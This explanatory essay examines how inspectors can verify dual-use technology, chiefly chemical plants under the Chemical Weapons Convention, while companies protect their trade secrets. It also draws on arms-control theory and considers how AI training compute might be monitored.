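# Verifying dual-use technology while protecting company secrets

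## What companies protect and what verifiers need to know

Dual-use technology has legitimate civilian uses but can also be used for weapons or to cause other serious harm. Companies make most of it. Governments want assurance that nobody is misusing it, but outsiders who check may see things that a company's competitors would pay for.

A single chemical step turns thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, into mustard agent, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. An inspector who visits a thiodiglycol plant under the treaty of the same name needs to know whether the company reported its output correctly and whether any of it is missing, but not how the company makes it more cheaply than its rivals do. Yet a chemical engineer could work out that method from the reactors and gauges the inspector walks past, and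 it may be the most valuable thing the company has.

American officials tried out such a visit at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. One member of the team, a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant, had the job of spying on it. He looked around, read plant records, and worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this may have been a worst case, because he had two and a half days, no inspection duties, and looser supervision than his colleagues.

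*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. The word also covers checking a claim where no treaty exists, such as an AI company's claim that its model will not help anyone make a weapon.

Several fields have faced this conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare relevant chemical activity and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under "managed access", the inspected side may shield unrelated secrets if it shows compliance by other means. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1997 advisory on FindLaw, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro warned that the treaty could affect ordinary businesses, including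 makers of cars, paper, electronics and pens. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added them, but failed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material and plants stay civilian. Missiles and bombers came under separate treaties between Washington and Moscow, the last of which has expired. Under export controls, a government decides through licences who may buy a sensitive machine or chemical, and may later make an end-use check to confirm that the approved user has the goods. Governments and outside evaluators have recently begun to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities. The most important secret in these tests is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the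 model. People still disagree about how much access evaluators should get and what they may publish.

### What counts as confidential

The U.S. Code (2021) definition of a trade secret covers almost any financial, scientific or technical information, but only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Federal judges ask juries to decide whether the information meets both conditions and whether it is really secret, as set out in the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*. The requirement for reasonable measures matters for inspections because a company that let outsiders into its plant without conditions would find it harder to argue later that it had guarded what they saw.

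Confidential business information is a much looser term. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that applies the chemical treaty to American firms, lists thirteen categories of it at 15 CFR 718.1. Much of the list in BIS's *Confidential Business Information* is predictable: pricing, financial data, sales and marketing, research data, and any plant design, process, technology or operating method. Less obvious entries include personnel data, patent data, any chemical structure, and the records a plant keeps to satisfy environmental and safety regulators. Another entry covers information about people and vehicles entering the site, but only people and private passenger cars leaving it. That entry therefore excludes departing goods lorries, the vehicles that would carry away a diverted chemical. The last category covers other trade secrets.

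As the rule is worded, most of these categories cover information regardless of its value. A chemical structure counts whether or not a rival would pay for it. Companies have to explain how disclosure would be likely to hurt them competitively only when they claim confidentiality for something outside the fields that BIS has already marked on its forms.

Two of the entries cover information that inspectors come to collect. One is any operating input or result that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or makes. The other is any commercial sale, shipment or use of a chemical. BIS also marks every field on many of the treaty's declaration forms as confidential. Inspectors therefore could not do their job if all confidential business information were kept from them. American law lets the information go to the OPCW but exempts it from public release, unless the government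 finds that disclosure is in the national interest.

### Three kinds of secret

People arguing about inspection tend to conflate commercial secrets, national-security secrets, and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, although disclosing each would harm different people.

When a commercial secret leaks, the company, its owners and its workers bear the loss, and a rival benefits. Customers may pay less for a while, though companies will spend less on research if they cannot keep the results to themselves. The harm is mostly financial, and in principle compensation can make up for it.

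A national-security secret belongs to a state, and its loss exposes the state's forces and people to an adversary. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, distinguished this worry from the commercial one and noted that it had recently been growing among governments. The two are easy to confuse because a government can find it convenient to talk about industry. American negotiators often stressed companies' trade secrets, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the need to shield military and intelligence sites from foreign spies was a much greater problem in the talks. In June 1991 the chemical industry's associations proposed random inspections at every plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients, provided companies could protect their legitimate business interests. The US government at first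 favoured the idea, but then pressed for a narrower scope because some sensitive military facilities also held controlled chemicals.

Knowledge that helps build a weapon differs from other secrets because leaking it can endanger people who have no connection with the company or either government. A company can sell its own recipe and a state can declassify its own files, but neither has the right to accept the risk of another nuclear-armed state on everyone else's behalf. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for future warhead inspections, where any inspectors from states without nuclear weapons might learn things that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids anyone to pass to them. A promise of confidentiality would not solve the problem, because the inspectors themselves are not allowed to have the information.

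The same piece of information can fall under all three headings. The design of a uranium enrichment plant, for example, is its owner's main asset, usually a state secret, and useful to anyone who wants a nuclear weapon. In practice, though, one concern usually dominates. Mayhew and colleagues write that IAEA inspections of civilian plants protect sensitive information mainly to prevent the theft of intellectual property such as process design. For warheads, the main concern is national security.

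Leaks can also harm verification itself, because companies that have seen secrets leak will cooperate less next time. An OPCW (2008) supplement on confidentiality tells officials to grade information by the damage its disclosure could do to the treaty and the organisation, as well as to a state, a firm or an individual.

### Where information gets out

The company owns the secret but is not usually a party to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, which then pass laws that bind firms. A company's government therefore acts as an intermediary with the verifier, collecting the company's data, sending escorts with the inspectors, and deciding what to label confidential. Greco noticed that the draft treaty let states and the OPCW's director-general designate information as confidential but did not mention the companies that owned it. The final text, OPCW's *Annex on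 the Protection of Confidential Information*, kept that arrangement. Rival firms and foreign states, some of them allies, would like to have the information, and the public wants to know that nearby plants are safe.

Information can escape at four points: the declaration, the visit, the measurement or test, and the report.

A company files a declaration before inspectors arrive. A study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, suggested that a trained engineer could combine individually harmless items in a declaration with other available information to reconstruct the company's technology. It also found that many chemical companies were already using law firms and consultants as go-betweens to obtain competitors' regulatory filings under false pretences. The association wanted companies to declare production in broad ranges rather than exact figures.

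During a visit, container labels can reveal the purity of a raw material and who supplied it. Instrument panels may show the temperature and pressure of a reaction. Pipework means little to a layman, but an engineer who can compare it with the plant's diagrams may be able to work out how material flows through the process. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the paperwork was probably a greater risk than anything on the factory floor, because production records list customers, suppliers and yields in one place.

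Measurements can reveal more than intended. Residue from a valve may contain traces of other products made on the same equipment. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) told Congress on behalf of its audit office that in the drug industry, a sample of the product may by itself be enough to give a competitor an advantage. A company can ask that samples be analyzed on site and that the results show only whether treaty-controlled chemicals are present.

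People who were never at the plant read the inspectors' report. Under the OPCW annex, the report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff can convert those facts into less sensitive forms before sharing the report more widely. At all four points, the annex lets the organisation require only the minimum information it needs to do its job.

### The companies' case

A chemical company's advantage is often small and took years to build. The basic routes to most bulk chemicals are already in print, so producers compete on know-how, such as the order and timing with which operators feed a reactor, a slightly different temperature at one step, or a catalyst that wastes less. A 1983 figure cited by the Office of Technology Assessment put the average time and cost of developing and testing a new pesticide at ten years and $25 million. New drugs that reached the market in the 1980s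 took an average of twelve years and roughly $194 million each, in 1990 dollars. A rival who obtains the result avoids most of that time and expense. Patents offer limited protection because they publish the idea, many process improvements are too modest to qualify, and some countries do not enforce them. Companies therefore rely on secrecy, which they cannot restore once it is lost.

Companies also have little remedy after a leak. The first sign may be a foreign competitor selling a product at a price too low to include any research costs, and the company has to prove theft to recover damages. The OPCW accepts no liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. A leak might ruin a small firm that depends on a single difficult reaction, though a large firm might survive it.

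An inspection can harm a company even if no secret is revealed. One industry official told Brock's team that the worst case would be a minor technical error followed by a headline that the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection.

Nearly all the companies that run these risks have done nothing wrong. UNIDIR accepts that inspectors at chemical factories will normally see only peaceful activity. Under the treaty, honest firms put their property at risk so that inspectors can catch others cheating, and it is not obvious why those firms should bear that risk.

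### The verifiers' case

Verifiers answer that the same equipment can make both the weapon and the product. Chemical agents, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need a large, specialised industry, and nearly all their ingredients have ordinary commercial uses. If inspectors stayed away from commercial plants, they would miss the places where a cheat could most easily hide. They also cannot visit only the suspicious plants, because states seldom join a treaty that treats them with more suspicion than their neighbours.

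An honest company and a cheat will give the same reason for covering up a reactor. If inspectors must always accept that reason, they will find nothing. UNIDIR warns that a violator may use verification to obtain a "clean bill of health". A weak inspection can then do more damage than none, because other states will trust the result and become less vigilant.

Greco concluded in 1991 that excessive confidentiality can also undermine the trust a treaty needs. He found that allegations of misconduct against IAEA staff had been few and not very significant. The main worry by then was whether the agency could give early warning of the spread of nuclear weapons.

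The verifiers' most practical argument is that inspections add little to a risk companies already face. A thief would find it easier to bribe or hire an employee than to plant a spy in an international team and hope the team is sent to the right factory. In a 1992 survey, eight of the eleven American chemical companies that replied reported attempts to take proprietary information. They reported 21 incidents in total, and current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of them. The numbers are rough because few companies replied and victims had more reason to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment still concluded that the treaty would increase the industry's exposure only marginally.

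The industry largely came to accept this view. Fred Webber, the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified in favour of the treaty at the Senate hearings. In FAS's *Industry, business support CWC* he recalls that his members began with many of the same worries, then helped to write the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly. The first seven American companies to receive inspectors told Brock that they had been able to protect their secrets. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only seven firms were reporting on themselves, within months of the visits, and the loss of secrets is often discovered late.

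The remaining dispute is over the few cases where a verifier cannot settle a suspicion without taking something the company or its government wants to keep. Chemical samples are the clearest example. American law forbids OPCW inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, and lets the president block a challenge inspection, the short-notice visit that one member can demand when it suspects another. Both provisions are meant to protect national security and proprietary information. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* argued that inspectors would rarely need an outside laboratory, but that when they did, its analysis might be crucial to establishing whether a country had cheated. CRS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a briefing by Congress's research service, raised another objection, that other governments could use the American restrictions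 as an excuse for their own.

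## Why stronger verification tends to reveal more

A sample that would settle a suspicion about a chemical plant can also show the testing laboratory what else the plant makes. Governments face the same problem with each other, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) call the transparency-security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they use it to explain why countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides a lot of money.

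Each side may expect the other to cheat, but Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a country that wanted to prove its good faith could let inspectors go wherever they liked. Countries refuse because inspectors with free access to a military base may learn how best to attack it, as well as whether it holds banned weapons.

### A bargain with two limits

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. Inspectors need enough access that the risk of being caught deters cheating. But if they learn too much, their own government would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if the access needed to deter cheating would reveal that much.

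Secret cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the extra value the agreement creates for the two sides, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat gains by acquiring the weapon instead of suffering the punishment, k is the cost of one attempt, and λ is the chance the attempt succeeds. τ is the chance the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. The bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon now exists or because the other side detected the attempt first.

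Better monitoring raises τ. If monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying, some imperfect level of it would always be enough to make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, monitoring also reveals other information, and the inspected country has to consider how the other side will use it, because the other side cannot make a binding promise not to.

An example with invented numbers shows how the limits interact. Suppose a cheat gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 40 if caught. With a detection chance of p, cheating is worth 10(1 − p) − 40p on average, which falls to zero when p is 20 percent, so inspectors need at least that chance of detecting it. If the access they need for this exposes secrets worth 3, and the agreement is worth 5 to the inspected side, that side gains 2 by signing. Now suppose the civilian and military uses of the equipment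 look so alike that inspectors must see twice as much to reach the same 20 percent. The exposure doubles to 6, and the inspected side would lose 1 by signing, so it refuses even if it never meant to cheat.

Heavier punishment can substitute for access. If the penalty for getting caught were 90, a 10 percent chance of detection would be enough. Inspectors might then need to see only half as much, which would bring the exposure back down to 3.

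### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods. The starkest is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Almost all the obstruction happened at presidential palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein lived in them. The office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also protected him personally. He had reason to worry, because the US government was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

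Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is a strong claim, because a government already working to remove Saddam might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspectors. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and governments thought only inspections could show which it was making. Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

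The superpowers also mostly limited what they could count from a distance. A proposed freeze on missiles, which would have required inspections, failed in 1964. SALT I, signed in 1972, limited missile launchers, which satellites could see. Intermediate-range missiles were smaller and carried on vehicles, so a ban on them required inspectors. Washington at first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, until officials considered what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right. According to Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, insiders called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant.

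The 1987 INF Treaty let each side monitor the gate of one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory made the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers devised an X-ray sensor to check the second stage, where the two differed, without opening the missile's canister. The Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

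The agreement came about partly because of the sensor and partly because Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were hiding disorganisation more than military secrets. The severity of the trade-off therefore depended partly on the leaders' opinions, and it changed when they changed their minds. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic upheavals, such as a change of leadership, can create opportunities for arms control.

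These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very large contests, but this figure doesn't show how much of the spending it caused. Coe and Vaynman also picked the cases for their variety, so the cases cannot show how often the trade-off is the decisive obstacle.

### What the technology itself does

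Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on how the equipment looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more inspectors need to see. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration tends to be higher where the technology is cheap, and it determines what else inspectors will see during an inspection.

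In the invented example, poor distinguishability doubled the exposure because inspectors had to enter more rooms. High integration would also increase exposure, because each room would contain more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties as follows, including where they place some technologies.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Little access needed, but much to lose from it: warships, aircraft, artillery |
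| Military use hard to recognise | Close access needed, but little else to lose: production of nuclear material, chemical weapons | Close access needed and much to lose from it: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". Space technology entered it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and by then armies and businesses depended on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that disclosures during inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks failed.

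Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies as 29 episodes, because some technologies changed position over time. By their own grading, 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five neither support nor contradict it. The moderate one is modern biotechnology, which has a treaty despite being in the dead zone, though the treaty has no inspectors. The five neutral episodes are early firearms, hypersonic vehicles, and the airships, railcars and torpedoes that victors restricted after a war.

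The score is less impressive than it looks. More than half the episodes involve technologies with the same combination of properties, easy to recognise and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe graded both the technologies and the outcomes, and they counted export controls and terms imposed on defeated countries as agreements. They treat early rockets as strong support, although the combination of properties rockets had should have made agreement difficult but possible, and none emerged. They also count motor vehicles as support, but there may be no treaty on those only because nobody wanted one.

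The theory also competes with other explanations. Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to where the rockets were launched from. Military missiles had moved into silos while civilian launchers stayed on large open pads, so each side could have told them apart even without better satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish, with a narrow military role but very wide civilian use. Yet on the grid they put chemicals among the cases where inspection is possible and biotechnology in the dead zone. They justify the chemical placement by the weapons' narrow military role, but biological weapons have a narrow role too. The grid therefore cannot explain by itself why chemical plants have international inspectors and biological ones do not, though it does help to explain why the chemical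 industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe place the production of nuclear material, including uranium enrichment, among the technologies whose civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart but which have few uses. The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or the core of a bomb, so inspectors must go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials still feared in 1967 that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no security worries beyond the civilian nuclear programme.

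Vaynman and Volpe did not classify AI, and they excluded components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons in themselves. In their conclusion, they predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. Only access to a system's inner workings would show whether its use was military, and that access could reveal a great deal about other products and forces. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, though a violation might then be discovered only after it had done damage.

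The computing that trains AI models may be easier to watch than the models. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, puts it somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial installation that draws a lot of power. Yet the same cluster may serve a commercial product one week and an intelligence agency the next. On Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, the building would be easy to recognise, but not the work inside it. An agreement that only counted chips might therefore avoid the dead zone, but one that required checking what the chips were doing probably would not.

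### Better analysis of the same data

A host can decide where inspectors go and how long they stay, and can confiscate their notes, but it can't stop them looking around or find out what they remember. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, contrasts the inspector with a mounted camera, whose resolution and line of sight the two sides can fix in advance. Vaynman calls this advantage "demonstrable control", meaning that a tool collects only what the parties agreed and the inspected side can check that it does. Older equipment often offers more of this control because everyone knows what it can do, while a government may not want to explain its latest sensor to a rival. Vaynman judged that AI would offer little of it, since algorithms are secret and nobody can be sure what they will extract, and that using AI for monitoring would make agreements less likely.

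In August 2026 Daley took this further by imagining an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size, and monitors check the declarations against records of chip use. A single record might reveal nothing, but a series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power consumption, satellite images and hiring, the records could suggest when the next model was due. The American chemical industry similarly worried that an engineer could piece together a process from harmless declarations. Software can do this with far more data, and better software can later analyse records handed over today.

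Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A country that fears what others will infer hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Better analysis can remove some of that doubt, but it also makes it harder to limit what others can infer, so the country assumes the worst and restricts access further. Domestic opponents in the other country cite the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which renew the first country's fear. A technically better monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

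Each step is plausible, but Daley gives no example of the whole cycle at work. The sensor at the Soviet factory gate is evidence against it, because better technology there reduced what inspectors had to see. But that sensor measured one agreed property of one type of object, while records of computing use can be interpreted in many ways, and nobody can list them all in advance.

Daley's remedy is "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore the rest would not be enough. Cryptographic methods might provide part of this, but Daley admits that nobody knows whether filterability can work for AI computing against a hostile state. It also would not limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

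### Who decides what is enough

In the worked example, the required chance of detection could be calculated as 20 percent because the gains and losses were given. Real governments have to guess them, and the guesses are partly political. Daley's evidence is the early-1960s attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

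Neither side based its number of inspections on seismic measurements. In August 1960, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviets proposed three inspections, while the Americans suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew the idea altogether, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said three would be enough and regarded any more as tantamount to spying. Kennedy's officials disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed.

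After two conversations without an interpreter, the Soviets believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In December 1962, Khrushchev gave up what the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* calls his absolute opposition to inspections and wrote to Kennedy to accept the lower number. Kennedy had to tell him that there had been a misunderstanding.

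The technical doubt was real, though. When experts met in Geneva in 1958, they had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion. They broadly agreed on a monitoring network, but the Soviets estimated that it would leave 20 larger tremors a year unexplained, while the Americans estimated 100. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes measuring what instruments can detect as a scientific task, but deciding whether that is acceptable as "ultimately a political question". The paper finds that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, and they carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks.

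Five inspections would not necessarily have saved the ban. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and in July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three he had accepted. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. The episode supports Daley's narrower point that better instruments cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept.

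### From states to companies

Coe and Vaynman would regard most commercial factories as easy to inspect. Their example of a country with little to fear from inspectors is one with a free press, where the relevant sites belong to civilian firms with no role in defence. A defence ministry might agree, but the factory's owner might not.

In some ways, a company should be able to safely show inspectors more than a military base could. Money can compensate a company for a leak, but not a country that loses a war because of one. Many commercial secrets also lose value as rivals develop their own methods. And in Coe and Vaynman's model, access has an upper limit because nobody can stop the monitoring government from using what it has learned, whereas a court can sometimes stop a competitor from doing so.

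Each of these advantages has limits. Compensation and court orders are of little use to a company that cannot prove the theft. Repeated visits may expose new secrets as fast as the old ones lose their value. Paying an AI company for stolen weights would not protect people the thief then used the model to harm. A foreign government may also gain from industrial espionage, and Vaynman and Volpe note that a commercial loss can then become a security problem.

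The larger difference is that a government weighing an arms agreement considers both what the country gains and what it loses, while a company may only lose. Take again the agreement that is worth 5 and exposes secrets worth 3. If the country gains the 5 and one company loses the 3, the country is 2 better off overall, but the company has good reason to fight the agreement. The government could pay the company 3 and still come out ahead. If the secrets are worth 6, a government that ignores the company's loss will sign an agreement that leaves the country 1 worse off. Officials therefore need to know how much the company would lose, but the company knows this best and has an interest in exaggerating it.

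An AI agreement would put several kinds of company in this position. Daley expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers to carry out much of the monitoring, and notes that each has different secrets and incentives. A cloud provider might willingly hand over records showing how a laboratory trains its models, but refuse to identify its other customers.

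## Inspecting chemical plants under controlled access

Arms control had affected few private companies before the Chemical Weapons Convention. The INF Treaty let Soviet inspectors visit two American missile contractors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention applied to a whole industry. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants when the Office of Technology Assessment studied the convention's likely effects in 1993.

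### What the companies wanted

Part of the American chemical industry had made poison gas in the First World War, and it successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. By 1978, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported a full ban, its members no longer made the weapons. They had also seen napalm and Agent Orange damage manufacturers' reputations during the Vietnam War, and they preferred helping to write the inspection rules to having diplomats impose them.

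In September 1989, companies and trade associations representing about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity met the negotiators in Canberra. An industry group then met regularly in Geneva to advise them. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American association's working group, said it had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what would work technically. Several of the treaty's protections came from industry requests, including the option of analysing samples on site and the annex on confidential information.

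The chemical industry helped write the rules for its own inspection, and in 1991 it proposed random inspections at every plant capable of making weapons agents. The proposal would have opened more plants to inspection than governments eventually accepted. It was also partly self-interested, because the plants that made dual-use chemicals were mostly in Western countries and broader inspections would have spread the burden to producers elsewhere.

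### A routine inspection

A routine inspection checks a declaration the company has already made. The treaty sorts the most important chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest ingredients, which have little or no civilian use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that are close to a weapon but have modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, the solvent used in pen ink. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, some of them former weapons. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals are also subject to inspection, because someone could convert their equipment to make weapons.

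The table combines the American thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* with the notice periods in the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Type of site | Yearly amount above which inspectors may come | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams in total | 24 hours | No general limit |
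| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms of the incapacitating agent BZ, 1 metric ton of the toxic chemicals PFIB or amiton, or 10 metric tons of any other | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 metric tons in total | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons in total | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The OPCW uses an algorithm to choose sites, which takes into account the risk a plant poses and when it was last inspected. Inspectors have visited British Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average, and Schedule 1 sites every two to three.

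When the OPCW announces a visit to an American plant, the State Department notifies the company in writing and BIS asks whether the company consents. If it refuses, BIS seeks an administrative warrant, a court order that does not require evidence of a crime. BIS also offers to send its host team early. These are the American officials who will accompany the inspectors, and they can help the company prepare its briefing, sort its records and plan what the inspectors will see.

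A British site usually receives two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples. They arrive knowing little about how the plant works, because companies do not declare their manufacturing processes. A company representative therefore begins by briefing them on the site, its products, its safety rules and any confidentiality concerns. The briefing can last up to three hours and does not count towards the time limit for the inspection. British officials find that one hour is usually enough.

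The inspectors then tour the site, often by car, and agree on a plan for the rest of the visit. They may follow a process from the raw material tanks, along the production line and past the outside of the reactors, to the waste treatment area. They check whether the activity matches the declaration, whether any chemicals have gone missing, and whether the plant is making any undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

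After checking the records, the inspectors give the host team a draft of their findings. The host team reviews it with the company and suggests corrections, and the leaders of both teams sign the final version. The inspectors do not give a pass or fail mark. The OPCW issues its full report about two weeks after the inspectors return to The Hague, and the company has 90 days to tell BIS what the visit cost.

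American officials promise to protect confidential business information that has no bearing on the inspection, but only if the company identifies it. This is reasonable, since officials cannot guess which gauges are sensitive. However, it favours large companies, which can spare engineers and lawyers to go through the plant beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that companies might take excessive precautions. For example, a company might buy an expensive shroud to hide a gauge when tape would do.

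The leader of the host team decides whether a request for access is reasonable, which creates a conflict of interest. This matters less at a private plant, because the treaty holds governments responsible for what companies do on their territory, so an honest government has little reason to protect a firm that is cheating. The conflict is more serious when the government is running the weapons programme itself, because it then has a strong reason to protect the plant.

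Governments can also reject individual inspectors, but a rejection takes effect only after 30 days so that it can't be used to delay a visit. Recruitment is a harder problem for the OPCW, because people who have worked in chemical companies are the best at inspecting plants but would also be the best at spying on them.

### Records and samples

Records are often the best evidence that no material has gone missing, but disclosing them also poses the greatest risk to company secrets. Inspectors may want to compare the raw materials a plant has used with the product it has shipped. To do this properly, they need to know the yield, the share of raw material that the process turns into product. The Office of Technology Assessment listed yields among the data that companies should not normally have to show inspectors.

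Suppose a plant uses 100 tons of an ingredient that could make at most 100 tons of product, and it ships 80 tons. If the yield is 80 percent, nothing is missing, but if it is 90 percent, the plant should have made 90 tons, so 10 tons have gone somewhere else. To reveal less to competitors, the company could show inspectors only that the yield is between 78 and 82 percent. The inspectors could still rule out a loss of more than 2 tons, though for some chemicals 2 tons would be too much to leave in doubt.

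A company can also keep separate records for the chemicals the treaty covers, so inspectors don't need to see its other records. But the company has to separate them honestly, and some inspectors may ask for all the plant's production records to check that it has. During a trial inspection in the United States, the host company put a locked container on the site for sensitive drawings and documents that inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

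Chemical samples could answer some questions more directly, although a company can ask that the results show only whether the samples contain treaty-controlled chemicals. Instruments permanently installed on the production line could reduce the need for visits, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that plant operators might tamper with them or cause them to give false readings, so it recommended only limited use alongside inspections.

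The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, less than a week before it took effect, and the United States set its own limits on inspectors. It bans sending samples abroad, and officials must obtain a warrant if a company refuses entry. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, which must specify the place and purpose of the search. If a site has three owners and they all refuse, officials need three warrants. Most other countries do not require a magistrate to approve an inspection, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries.

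### A challenge inspection

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites, but a challenge inspection can take place anywhere on a member state's territory, including a military base or an undeclared factory. Once a member state requests one, the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it. To do so, at least 31 of the council's 41 members, a three-quarters majority, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the inspection.

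*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the detailed timetable. The accused government learns which site the inspectors want at least 12 hours before they reach its point of entry, usually an airport. The requesting country proposes a perimeter around the site. If the accused government objects, it can propose another, but the new perimeter must include everything inside the original.

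The host must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, even if the two sides have not agreed where it runs. They can negotiate for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's proposed perimeter applies. The host must therefore let inspectors into the site they requested within 108 hours of their arrival. The US Defense Department regards the full 108 hours as an absolute right, but others dispute this. The wait is much shorter at most declared sites, where the host must get the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

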